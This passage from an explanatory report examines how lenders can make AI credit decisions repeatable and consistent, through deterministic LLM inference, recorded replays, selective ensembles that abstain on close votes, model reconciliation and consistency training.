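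At a higher temperature the bank can fix the random seed instead. On a shared server this works only if the random numbers belong to the request. If the software draws one stream of random numbers for a whole batch, Ruth's file may get different numbers depending on its place in the batch. SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models, solves this by computing the random numbers from the seed with a fixed formula, as described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*. For each token $i$ it adds a random number $g_i$ to the score and picks the token with the highest total:

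$$\arg\max_i\left(\frac{z_i}{T}+g_i\right)$$

If the $g_i$ follow the Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability that the temperature formula gives it. The same seed produces the same choice, unless a rounding difference swaps the order of two nearly equal totals.

The bank should also keep the model version, the software, and the type and number of chips the same. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small open models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, combining two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answer to a given problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. For two models that answered without long reasoning, the standard deviation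 of accuracy was just under 2 points. Fixing the chips removes part of this variation, but the batch size still changes with the number of customers.

### More digits

Rounding differences shrink if the computer keeps more digits. Language models commonly use a 16-bit number format called BF16, which keeps two or three significant digits, so it stores 1.00012 as 1. The 32-bit format, FP32, keeps about seven.

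In one of Yuan and colleagues' BF16 examples, a model gave "know" and "have" probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% as the next word in one set-up, and 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so the software picked "know" in the first and "have" in the second. On a second set of mathematics problems, changing the set-up altered some part of more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

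FP32 takes about twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the model's numbers in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32. Neither method guarantees identical runs, because 32-bit sums also depend on the order of addition.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) is about how changing the precision can itself change decisions. A bank should treat a switch from 16 to 32 bits as an update and run its frozen test set first. It also has to record the precision with each decision, or a later replay may not match.

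### Keeping the order of addition constant

Batch-invariant software removes the effect of batch size by adding the same numbers in the same order however busy the server is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. Ordinary software might compute it as $(a+b)+(c+d)$ when the server is quiet and as $((a+b)+c)+d$ when it is busy. Batch-invariant software always uses the same grouping, even when another would be faster.

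Thinking Machines identified three operations in a language model that need this treatment:

- **Normalisation** rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, which requires the sum of their squares. In the batch-invariant version, one core does the whole sum for a token. Some cores are idle when the batch is small, but small batches finish quickly anyway.
- **Matrix multiplication** multiplies the model's stored numbers by those computed from the file and adds up the products. Ordinary software changes the size of the blocks it works on, and even the chip instructions it uses, to suit the batch. The batch-invariant version uses one configuration for everything, which made this operation about 20% slower.
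- **Attention** combines information from all the earlier tokens, so its sums grow with the length of the text and several cores may have to share one. Ordinary software chooses the number of pieces according to how much work the chip has. It might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of a piece instead, which gives three pieces of 256 and one of 232 at any load.

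Attention poses a further problem because the server stores intermediate results for tokens it has already processed. If it handles stored and new tokens separately, the way it groups the additions depends on how many tokens were stored. With blocks of 32 tokens, 80 stored tokens need three blocks and 48 new ones need two, making five, while 128 new tokens need only four. Thinking Machines' software puts the new results into the store before it starts adding, so the grouping is the same in both cases.

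These changes produced the 1,000 identical texts about Richard Feynman. LMSYS, the organisation that hosts SGLang, built on the changes and tested Qwen3-8B 50 times under various batching conditions. One test produced 18 different outputs in normal mode, while every test produced only one in deterministic mode.

### What it costs

Published slowdowns are hard to compare because some researchers report time and others report throughput, the number of tokens a server produces per second. For example, *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGLang's deterministic mode cut throughput by 24% to 36%. The table converts the results to the time needed for the same work, with normal mode as 1.

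| Test | Relative time in deterministic mode |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, Qwen3-8B | 2.1 at first, 1.6 with faster attention |
| LMSYS, Qwen3-8B, two attention programs | 1.24 to 1.46, average 1.34 |
| Gond and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues, three large models | up to 3.8 |

It is unclear how much of this slowdown is unavoidable. LMSYS attributes most of it to routines that have not yet been optimised, and *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more delay with routines tuned for one family of chips. Zhao and colleagues argue that a single fixed method can't be the fastest for both small and large batches. These views are compatible, since better routines could reduce the slowdown without eliminating it.

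### Support in late 2026

The two main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, both offer a deterministic mode but leave it off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. It works on many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, and the developers have tested it on more than a dozen model families, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists six attention programs that support the mode. One of the most common, FlashInfer, can't reuse stored results between requests while the mode is on, so a bank that puts the same long instructions before every file would have to process them again each time.

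Turning the mode on doesn't guarantee identical scores. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, checked whether the raw scores stayed the same to the last digit when the server

- batched requests differently
- split a prompt into pieces
- read a text all at once instead of generating it token by token
- reused stored results

They tested two configurations each of vLLM and SGLang. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four matched in every comparison. The fourth, an SGLang configuration, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between reading and generating. With Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every category. When only the batch changed, 65% to 86% of comparisons matched. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, so a bank should check that its own model is on the list and then run the comparison itself. A mismatch in the last digit rarely changes a decision, but it means the bank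 can't promise an exact replay.

Qin and colleagues also built a system, Vosti, and used software to prove that its scores don't depend on these variations. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. However, Vosti runs on only one chip at a time, and the proof assumes that some components, such as the compiler, work correctly.

### Checking tokens and redoing them

Batch-invariant software slows down every request on the server, including those that don't have to be repeatable. When only one of 11 requests had to be repeatable, SGLang's throughput fell from 931 tokens per second to 415. Gond and colleagues avoid this by generating tokens at full speed and checking them afterwards.

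Their method, LLM-42, relies on two facts. Most standard routines add in the same order whenever the batch has the same size, and checking many tokens at once is far cheaper than generating them one by one. With a window of four tokens, it works like this:

1. The server reads Ruth's file separately from other customers' prompts. This gives a first token, A, which is the same in every run.
2. It generates three more tokens, B, C and D, at full speed alongside other requests.
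3. It puts A, B, C and D through the same model together and computes which token should follow each of them. This gives a second version of B, C and D and a new token, E. The check always processes the same number of tokens, so it always adds in the same order.
4. If both versions of B, C and D match, the server releases them together with E.
5. If only B matches, the server releases B and the checked version of C. It discards the original C and D and continues from there.
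6. In both cases, it replaces the intermediate results stored during fast generation with those from the check. Otherwise, small differences in them could affect later tokens.

Every check yields at least one new token, so the process always makes progress. Larger windows take less computation to check per token but waste more work when a token fails, so LLM-42 checks short windows from several requests together.

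When one in 11 requests had to be repeatable, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, 2% below normal mode. When all requests had to be repeatable, it redid 0% to 11% of tokens, depending on the workload. It was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. The prototype still pauses every request briefly during a check. This approach would suit a bank that uses one server for both loan decisions and a general chat assistant, because only the loan decisions need checking.

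Zhao and colleagues keep the batch size constant instead. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt separately and then fills any empty places in the batch with dummy entries. CoRun had 15% to 324% higher throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. When there are few real requests, most of the computation is wasted on dummy entries. CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode when the batch had more than 64 places and only one real request. CoRun is better suited to rerunning thousands of saved files overnight than to answering applicants one at a time.

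### Who can use these measures

A bank that runs an open model on its own computers can use any of these methods. If it receives few applications, it can process them one at a time and may not need special software. Gond and colleagues reject this approach for busy servers because it is slow, but a small lender may not mind the delay.

Customers of a hosted model can set only what the provider allows, which may include the temperature, a seed and a dated version. The provider chooses the chips, the numerical precision and how requests are batched. Some reasoning models don't let customers set the temperature, including the two GPT-6 models in the CV study. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its 2024 documentation, offered a seed and a code for tracking changes to its system but promised only "mostly consistent" outputs.

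Such a customer can still keep good records. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that saves the model name, temperature and seed of each run, along with a hash of every prompt and response. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text changes the code. If the bank keeps the letter and a secure copy of its hash, it can later show that nobody has altered the letter, but not that the model would write the same letter again.

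If the provider cooperates, a customer could also check which model produced an answer without repeating the run exactly. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the provider commit in advance to a particular model and record the scores behind each answer. When a request is audited, the provider must prove how far those scores are from a more precise calculation with the promised model. Small gaps are normal rounding, while large ones suggest the provider ran something else.

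### What a replay can show

Suppose Ruth contests the bank's refusal two years later. If the bank has kept the model, her complete input, the software and the settings, and still has the same type of chip, it can reproduce the refusal and the written reason token by token. An auditor can repeat the run to check whether the bank's record is genuine.

The chip may be the hardest thing to keep the same between runs. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee, for example, doesn't cover different hardware, software versions or number formats. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose training anyone can repeat exactly on several kinds of processor, but its matrix multiplication was several times slower than with standard software.

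Training replays check whether a model was built the way its developer claims, which is a different question from Ruth's. *ReplayAudit* (2026) did this for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and reproduced all 2,100 tested steps exactly. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) argues that outsiders need this kind of check because nobody can audit a very large model by reading it, so they can only verify that the stated inputs produce the stated result.

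Identical repeated runs help explain a decision mainly because the bank can test the effect of changing one input at a time. If the model refuses a four-year loan and approves a three-year loan, the edit must have caused the difference, and the bank needs only two runs to find out. But the shorter term may not be the reason. Any edit changes the scores slightly, and if two tokens were nearly tied, an extra comma might also have led to an approval. The bank should therefore also try a few edits that ought to make no difference, such as £10 more income. If some of those also lead to approval, the three-year result is weak evidence that the length of the loan mattered.

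### Ruth and her neighbour

Identical runs don't make the model treat similar people alike. Suppose Ruth's neighbour has the same file except that he earns £10 more. The model gives "refuse" a probability of 51% for her and 49% for him, with the rest on "approve". At temperature zero, the bank refuses her and approves him, and every replay gives the same two results. Batch-invariant software doesn't change this, because it only keeps the calculation for each file the same.

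In this example, temperature zero increases the difference between the two cases. If the software drew tokens at random, each case would have about an even chance of approval. At temperature zero, a gap of two percentage points means that one is always refused and the other is always approved.

Making repeated runs identical has a similarly limited effect on sufficiency. An explanation that repeats Ruth's whole file now has a sufficiency of 1, because exact copies of the file always get the same decision. But a letter that gives her late payment as the reason still has a sufficiency below 1, because her neighbour has the same late payment and got the loan.

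### Does determinism hide uncertainty?

Joshi and colleagues argue against making identical outputs the default goal. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible outputs, so showing only one misrepresents the model. At temperature zero, for example, nobody at the bank would see how close Ruth's case was. Joshi and colleagues also report that testing one output per prompt underestimates how often models fail, and that some rare but dangerous outputs appear only across many samples.

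They propose two other goals. The first is to keep the frequencies of different outputs the same across seeds, machines and batches. The second is to keep the meaning the same even if the wording changes. Ruth would probably care more about the second goal than about identical wording, since different wording does her no harm if the letter gives the same decision and reason.

The objection is strong against relying on one run at temperature zero, but much weaker against batch-invariant software, which works at any temperature. The bank can run Ruth's file at a higher temperature with seeds 1 to 29 and record all the results, which shows their spread and still lets the bank replay every run. SGLang's developers recommend using different seeds to get varied but repeatable responses. Leaving the rounding differences in place would be a poor substitute because they depend on how busy the server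 is. Joshi and colleagues themselves want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty, not numerical noise.

If a hosted model doesn't let the bank set a seed or temperature, the bank can't replay a particular run, but it can still run the file 29 times and record how much the results vary.

The spread depends on the temperature, so the bank has to record the temperature too. The spread is not the probability that the refusal is correct. The bank also has to decide in advance which seed produces the official decision, or staff could pick the result they prefer. Suppose the bank always uses seed 1, which gives Ruth a refusal, and the 29 runs give 20 refusals and nine referrals. The bank can reproduce her refusal, but with nine of the other 28 seeds her file would have gone to a reviewer.

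## Combining models and declining to decide

The bank could count all 29 runs and give Ruth the most common decision, instead of relying on one official seed. It can also train many versions of its credit model and use their most common decision. A group of models whose outputs are combined into one decision is called an ensemble.

### Why close votes stay arbitrary

Suppose 70% of the models the bank's training process could produce would refuse Ruth and 30% would approve her. Two of these models, picked at random, disagree about her 42% of the time. If two randomly picked groups of 11 models each take a majority vote, the results differ 14% of the time, and with groups of 101 they almost never differ. The larger the group, the more likely its majority is to match the majority of all possible models.

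Voting helps far less when 51% of models would refuse the applicant and 49% would accept her. A vote of 101 models then refuses her 58% of the time, and two such votes disagree 49% of the time, almost as often as two single models. Cooper and colleagues point out that a bank with 101 models might refuse someone by 51 votes to 50, and that training two more models could reverse the result.

Black and colleagues replaced each of their 24 networks with a majority vote of 20 networks. This cut the share of applicants with conflicting decisions from 57% to 15.5% on German Credit, and from 8.2% to 2.1% on the Taiwanese credit data. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) note in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that many real ensembles are smaller because of cost, speed or licence terms.

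### Deciding only when the vote is clear

The remedy that Black and colleagues propose is abstention, in which the system refuses to decide a case and passes it to another process, usually a person. Their selective ensemble works like this:

1. Train $n$ models, each with its own random seed.
2. Run all of them on Ruth's file and count the votes. Call the count for the most common decision $n_A$ and the count for the runner-up $n_B$.
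3. Calculate how likely a split at least this uneven would be, in either direction, if the two decisions were equally common among all possible models.
4. If that probability is at most a chosen limit $\alpha$, return the most common decision. Otherwise abstain.

The third step is a two-sided binomial test. With $N=n_A+n_B$ and $n_A$ larger than $n_B$, the probability is

$$p=\frac{2}{2^N}\sum_{k=n_A}^{N}\binom{N}{k}$$

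With ten models and a limit of 0.05, a vote of 9 to 1 gives $2(10+1)/1024=0.021$, so the ensemble decides. A vote of 8 to 2 gives $2(45+10+1)/1024=0.109$, so it abstains. An ensemble of five can never decide at this limit, because even a unanimous vote gives $2/32=0.0625$. With 20 models, a vote of 15 to 5 is enough.

Black and colleagues prove that, for any file, the probability that the ensemble both gives an answer and differs from the most common answer among all possible models is at most $\alpha$. Among the answers it does give on a close case, the share that go against the majority can be much higher than $\alpha$. If the possible models split almost evenly over Ruth, a ten-model ensemble with $\alpha = 0.05$ answers only about 2% of the time, but nearly half of those answers go against the majority.

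A second result limits how often two selective ensembles differ. If each abstains on at most a share $\beta$ of cases, they differ on at most a share $2(\alpha+\beta)$, even when one abstaining while the other decides counts as a difference. This is because two ensembles can differ only if at least one abstains or departs from the most common answer. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.023$, the limit is 14.6%.

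The experimental results were much better than the limit suggests. On seven datasets, no two selective ensembles made opposite decisions about any test case. For runs that differed only in their seeds, the table compares the conflicts that remained under ordinary voting with the share of cases on which selective ensembles abstained.

| Dataset | Conflicts between ordinary votes of 20 | Abstentions, 10 models | Abstentions, 20 models |
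|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 15.5% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Taiwanese credit | 2.1% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Census income | 2.2% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Epileptic seizures | 1.3% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Warfarin doses | 3.0% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Clothing images | 2.6% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Bowel tissue images | 1.0% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

A stricter limit leads to more abstentions. At $\alpha=0.01$, an ensemble of ten models abstains unless all ten agree, and it abstained on 6.3% of the Taiwanese applicants and 45% of the German ones.

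Two selective ensembles could still treat Ruth differently, with one refusing her and the other abstaining. If 85% of possible models would refuse her, a ten-model ensemble refuses her 54% of the time and abstains in nearly all other cases. This is less harmful than one ensemble refusing her and another approving her, because a reviewer can still decide either way if the ensemble abstains. But a refusal letter should not imply that every such ensemble would have refused her.

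The bank already sends scores between 0.45 and 0.55 to a reviewer, but this can miss people about whom models disagree, because a single model can still give them a confident score. Black and colleagues cite earlier work in which confidence scores did not always track agreement between models.

Ensembles also made explanations more consistent. Black and colleagues averaged the gradients of the models in each ensemble and compared the results between ensembles. On average, ensembling roughly doubled agreement on their key measures, and agreement kept rising as they added models. Abstaining increased agreement markedly further only when the ensembles abstained often, as on the German Credit dataset.

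### Requiring a wider margin

Cooper and colleagues object that a reliable majority can still be arbitrary. Black and colleagues' test determines only which decision is more common, and with enough models it can do so even when the split is very narrow. With 101 models, a split of 61 to 40 passes at the 0.05 limit. With 10,000, a split of 5,100 to 4,900 passes, although nearly half of those models would have given the bank the opposite decision.

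Their own rule depends on the size of the majority. The ensemble abstains if a case's self-consistency is below a level the bank chooses. At a level of 0.75, 101 models must split at least 87 to 14 for the ensemble to decide. The 61-to-40 case has a self-consistency of 0.52, so the ensemble abstains.

The better rule depends on what the bank wants to promise. Black and colleagues' test is enough if the bank only wants to reach the same decision after retraining with new seeds. If the bank also sends Ruth a reason, it needs the wider margin, because a close split undermines the reason.

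The wider margin leads to far more abstentions. Cooper and colleagues also tried a version that abstains less often, called super ensembling, in which each of the 101 voters is a majority vote of 51 models. The table shows results at a level of 0.75 and gives a range where two demographic groups differed slightly.

| Data and model | Error of a single model | 101 models: abstentions, error on the rest | 101 votes of 51 models: abstentions, error on the rest |
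|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, random forests | 36–37% | 54%, 23–24% | 11%, 30–32% |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 33% | 22–23%, 28–29% | 4%, 31–32% |
| Old Adult, random forests, women | 9% | 11%, 4% | 2%, 7% |
| Old Adult, random forests, men | 21% | 28%, 11% | 5%, 17% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 23–24% | 21%, 18–23% | 4%, 22–26% |

The ensemble's error rate falls mainly because it declines to decide cases that models often get wrong. On Old Adult, the error rate was close to 40% on the declined cases, compared with 17% for single models on all cases.

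Super ensembling needs care because the first round of voting can hide a close split. If 60% of single models would refuse Ruth and their votes were independent, about 93% of the 51-model votes would refuse her. Her self-consistency would rise from 0.52 to 0.87, and the system would refuse her even though 40% of single models would not. In practice the models in each group share training data, so the effect is probably smaller.

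### Unanimous votes on medical images

Lockfisch and colleagues used the simplest rule, under which an ensemble answers only if all its models agree. They tested ensembles of two, five and ten models on five kinds of medical image.

Adding models makes the ensemble abstain more often under this rule, but less often under the binomial test on any case with a clear majority. If each model has a 95% chance of refusing Ruth, ten models are unanimous 60% of the time and 20 models only 36%. The binomial test returns a decision 91% of the time with ten models and more than 99% with 20.

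Stability improved for nearly every combination of images and model type, though by small amounts. On retinal scans, for example, two copies of one type of single model agreed on 94.6% of images. Of the images that a unanimous ensemble of ten answered, a second such ensemble gave the same answer on 96.2%. On breast ultrasounds, stability fell for two of the four model types, in one case from 90.0% to 87.9%. The ensembles may not have given opposite diagnoses, since an image also counts as unstable when the second ensemble abstains. The breast dataset also has only 546 training images and 156 test images.

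Accuracy on the answered images generally rose. On chest X-rays, however, the ensembles kept some errors that all their models shared.

Lockfisch and colleagues cite advice from medical statistics to train at least 200 models on resampled data, which often takes too much compute for large neural networks. They found that ensembles of five models differing only in their seeds reduced conflicting predictions substantially.

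### Editing models until they agree

The bank can try to find out which model is wrong instead of putting disagreements to a vote. In 2023, Aaron Roth and colleagues proposed a method for this called Reconcile. If one model gives a group of applicants an average risk of 60% and another gives the same group 40%, at least one average must be wrong, and the bank can check records of similar borrowers to see which is further off. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tested the method and found that it quickly made models' predictions almost identical.

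*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) presents a version for many models at once. The method repeatedly takes the pairs of models that disagree most and corrects the worse model in each pair. Suppose 45% of the past borrowers in the disputed group failed to repay, so the model that estimated 60% is the worse one, and the average estimate across all the models is 50%. If the method weights the real outcomes and this average equally, it lowers the model's estimates by $0.5\times 15+0.5\times 10=12.5$ points, to 47.5%. It keeps the correction only if the model's error on those past borrowers falls by a set amount, and then applies the same correction to new applicants about whom the two models disagree in the same direction.

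Two other steps can accompany this one. Local patching shifts a model's estimate for a new case if most of its errors on similar past cases were in the same direction. This can correct a mistake that all the models share, which comparing them in pairs can't detect. Outlier correction changes recorded outcomes that the models, on average, confidently contradict.

On four datasets, the researchers measured how often two of 25 good models gave probabilities more than five percentage points apart. Pairwise correction alone cut this rate by 91% to 99.8%, and all three steps together by 88% to 99%. Accuracy ranged from 0.7% lower to 2.6% higher than with averaging the models.

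These results show that models edited together agree with one another, but not that a bank would treat Ruth the same way if it repeated the whole process with new models and other past borrowers, which is the comparison Black and colleagues made. Outlier correction also calls for caution in lending, because it can record a borrower who didn't repay as having repaid if the models were sure she would. That change may correct a data error, or it may erase the only evidence of a risk the models had missed.

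### Voting with a language model

With a rented language model, the votes come from repeated runs instead of separately trained models. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how many runs it takes to get a stable majority. For each of 29 tasks, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two good answers 50 times, with the answers in random order. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the most common verdict. The majority verdict from 11 runs matched the one from all 50 with 95% probability on average, but the most variable tasks needed 15 runs.

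These numbers are a poor guide to a single case. A case that splits 80 to 20 needs a vote of seven runs for a 95% chance of getting its usual verdict, but one that splits 55 to 45 needs about 270. Yagubyan also drew the smaller votes from the same 50 runs that set the reference, which makes them more likely to match it.

A stable majority can still depend on the prompt's wording. When Yagubyan rewrote the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the tests across ten tasks and both models. The bank can also vote across several prompts, although Priest's vote over three writing styles reduced disagreement only slightly. A vote across different models would also depend partly on which models the bank included, since Yagubyan's two agreed on only 76% of verdicts.

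Newer models also produce close votes. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) ran a security check on AI-written programs ten times for each of 26 prompts, using several Claude models. The most common verdict came up in 81% of runs on average, and in about 83% with Claude Opus 4.8. A typical prompt thus split about 8 to 2, and a ten-run selective ensemble would abstain on that vote.

Some systems hide close votes by breaking ties with a fixed rule. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a medical billing system that runs a model several times and, in a tie, takes whichever option comes first in sorted order. If three runs return level 2, three return level 4 and one returns level 1, the system always picks level 2. The result is repeatable, but level 2 has no more support in the patient's records than level 4.

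Voting improves stability much more than accuracy. In tests on legal documents, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that a vote of three identical requests changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.4 and +0.4 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash had given the same answer to each question all 12 times, so such a vote could not change its answers. Voting across varied requests helped slightly on one set of questions but lowered the accuracy of some models on another. For one model, varied requests cost 2.0 cents per decision, compared with 0.9 cents for three identical requests.

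A vote improves accuracy only on cases that the model usually gets right. If the model is right in 40% of runs, a majority vote of 11 runs is right only 25% of the time. A model with lower accuracy in single runs can therefore overtake another after voting if more of its errors are occasional, as *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) found. In at least one study, voting also worked better than setting the temperature to zero, which switches off random sampling. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that a majority vote of three runs was more accurate than a typical single run, while temperature zero made the two tested models less accurate.

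For AI agents, abstaining works better than voting. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, because an early wrong action often leads an agent through the same mistaken steps each time. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of four models, to 87–88%, but those three models then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions.

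If a system reports probabilities, the bank may need fewer runs to spot unstable cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, five times on a set of grading decisions. About 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, and all of those cases had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Abstaining in that range would have caught all the changes, along with any stable cases in the same range.

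### Explaining an ensemble

Training many small models takes little time. Cooper and colleagues report that even super ensembling takes under an hour on common datasets. Explaining the result is harder, because the decision to refuse Ruth now comes from 101 calculations that may have used her file differently.

SHAP makes this easier because its formula is a weighted sum of scores. The SHAP values of an average score are therefore the average of the models' SHAP values. The bank can apply this averaging to the average risk or to the share of models that refuse her. Explaining 101 models would take about 17 minutes at ten seconds per explanation, the slowest rate Hwang and colleagues described.

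Bensmail's warning that an average explanation may fit none of the models matters less here, because the ensemble as a whole made the decision. But the average can hide disagreement among the models. If Ruth's existing credit lines count against her in half the models and for her in the other half, their average contribution may be so close to zero that the letter won't mention them.

Haghighat and colleagues suggest training one interpretable model to imitate the reconciled predictions. If the bank uses that model to make decisions, the explanations describe the calculation behind each decision, though the bank has to repeat the stability tests on it. If the bank still uses the ensemble to make decisions and the interpretable model only to explain them, those explanations may be wrong wherever the two give different predictions.

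### Who has to wait for a person

An abstention usually means a delay for the applicant and work for the bank. Banerjee and colleagues distinguish two mistakes a system can make in choosing which cases to refer: sending a reviewer a decision that was already right, which wastes effort, and letting a wrong decision through unchecked, which can harm the applicant. Their method refers a case when the ensemble's vote is close or when small changes to the input shift the models' predictions. Ensembles let far fewer wrong decisions through than a single model checked in this way, but referred moderately more cases.

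Abstentions can also affect some groups more than others. In Cooper and colleagues' results for Old Adult, the ensemble of 101 random forests abstained on 28% of men and 11% of women. On German Credit, Black and colleagues' ten-model ensembles abstained on 33% of younger applicants and 25% of older ones. Cooper and colleagues argue that it is arguably better to refer more people from one group than to give that group more arbitrary and less accurate decisions, and they report that large gaps were rare in their experiments. Their argument depends on the people referred getting a fair and reasonably quick review, so the bank should track waiting times and final outcomes for each group.

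Reviewers may be inconsistent too. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the reviewer gets every referred case right, but Yagubyan cites a study by Clark and colleagues in which people who judged computer-written text contradicted each other about 20% of the time. If loan officers did the same and the bank referred 4% of its applicants, the outcome for about 0.8% of all applicants would depend on which officer reviewed the file. The figure could be higher, because the referred files are the difficult ones.

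Unlike another model voting on the same file, however, a loan officer can ask Ruth why she paid late or request a recent payslip, and the new facts may settle a case that the original file left open. To find out how consistent its officers are, the bank can have two of them decide some of the same referred files without seeing the models' votes or each other's decisions.

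## Training for consistency and moving rules into code

Voting and referral work around an unstable model without changing it. A bank that trains its own model can also try to make it more consistent, and any bank can move rules into code so that its model has less to decide.

### Smoother models

A neural network passes Ruth's file through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and then applies a simple function. Suppose the simple functions don't stretch the distance between two files. If one layer's weights can stretch that distance by a factor of at most 3 and the next layer's by at most 2, the two layers together can stretch it by at most 6. Multiplying the limits of all the layers therefore gives a cap on the whole network's Lipschitz constant.

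Henry Gouk and colleagues used this in a training method in 2021. After each update, the software checks how much each layer can stretch distances. If the limit is 2 and a layer has reached 2.5, the software multiplies its weights by 0.8. With four layers, a limit of 2 caps the network's constant at 16, and a limit of 1 caps it at 1.

Khan and colleagues used the method to train the same four-layer network with a strict limit, a loose one and none. They then explained the outputs with SHAP and two other attribution methods. With all three, the strict limit brought the explanations of neighbouring cases closer together. It also made the network much less accurate on the two image datasets for which they report accuracy:

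| Limit on each layer | Accuracy on handwritten digits | Accuracy on small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 49.7% |
| Loose | 96.9% | 49.1% |
| Strict | 80.9% | 32.8% |

The loose limit lowered performance by less than one percentage point, so a bank could start with it. But the experiment provides little evidence about near-identical cases, because "neighbouring" covered the closest half of all pairs.

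Some of the improvement may also come from scale alone. If a bank halves every score and every threshold, the Lipschitz constant and the SHAP values halve too. The distances between explanations also halve, but every applicant gets the same decision and the same reasons in the same order. A bank that trains a smoother model should therefore compare flip rates and the ranking of reasons as well as the distances between explanations.

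A limit on steepness also restricts how much relevant facts can change the score. Suppose the bank has rescaled late payments so that ten count as 1, and the model's Lipschitz constant is 0.5. Removing Ruth's only late payment moves her file by 0.1, so her score can fall by at most 0.05, from 0.558 to 0.508. The bank would still send her file for review, even if past borrowers like her without a late payment nearly always repaid. To detect this, the bank can remove one late payment from many files and compare the average fall in score with the difference in actual repayment rates between similar borrowers with and without a late payment.

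### Training a language model to ignore wording

Consistency training rewards a language model for giving matching answers to equivalent prompts. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a general form of the objective:

$$\max_\theta\;\Big[J(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)\big]\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers and $J$ for the ordinary training goal, such as giving good answers. The prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equivalent, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the model's answers to them, and $\phi$ is 0 if the answers match and −1 if they don't. If the answers conflict in 20% of pairs, the average of $\phi$ is −0.2. The bank chooses $\lambda$, the weight on consistency.

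The first term is essential because a model that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score on the second. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on reworded yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When they rewarded only consistency, the model learned to answer "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance.

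Adding a term for correct answers solved the problem. On 158 questions, the flip rate fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy also fell, from 84.2% to 82.3%, but that could be chance. On a second set of X-rays, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8%. A lender would find this method harder to copy because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could use the outcomes of the loans it made, plus refused applications on which several experienced officers independently agreed.

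The reward also has to measure the right thing. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, wanted a model to give men and women equally informative advice about jobs and investments. Their training method works like this:

1. The model gets a question in two versions, one from a man and one from a woman, and writes three answers to each.
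2. Software gives each answer a reward $R$.
3. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely, with limits on how far the model can change.

The reward is $R=\alpha H+\beta F$, where $\alpha+\beta=1$. $H$ is the rescaled entropy of the text, a measure of how varied its symbols are. $F$ rises as the entropy gap between the two versions shrinks.

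Entropy depends only on how often each symbol appears. Approving Ruth and refusing her neighbour has the same entropy as refusing Ruth and approving her neighbour, so the reward would score these opposite decisions as perfectly consistent.

The results are weak even by this measure. With a very small Llama model, average entropy for job questions was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. But the gap before training could have been due to chance ($p=0.07$), as could the gap for investment questions ($p=0.16$). Of 51 questions, three had a statistically significant gap before training and two had one afterwards, about as many as chance would produce. A bank that used this method should reward matching decisions instead.

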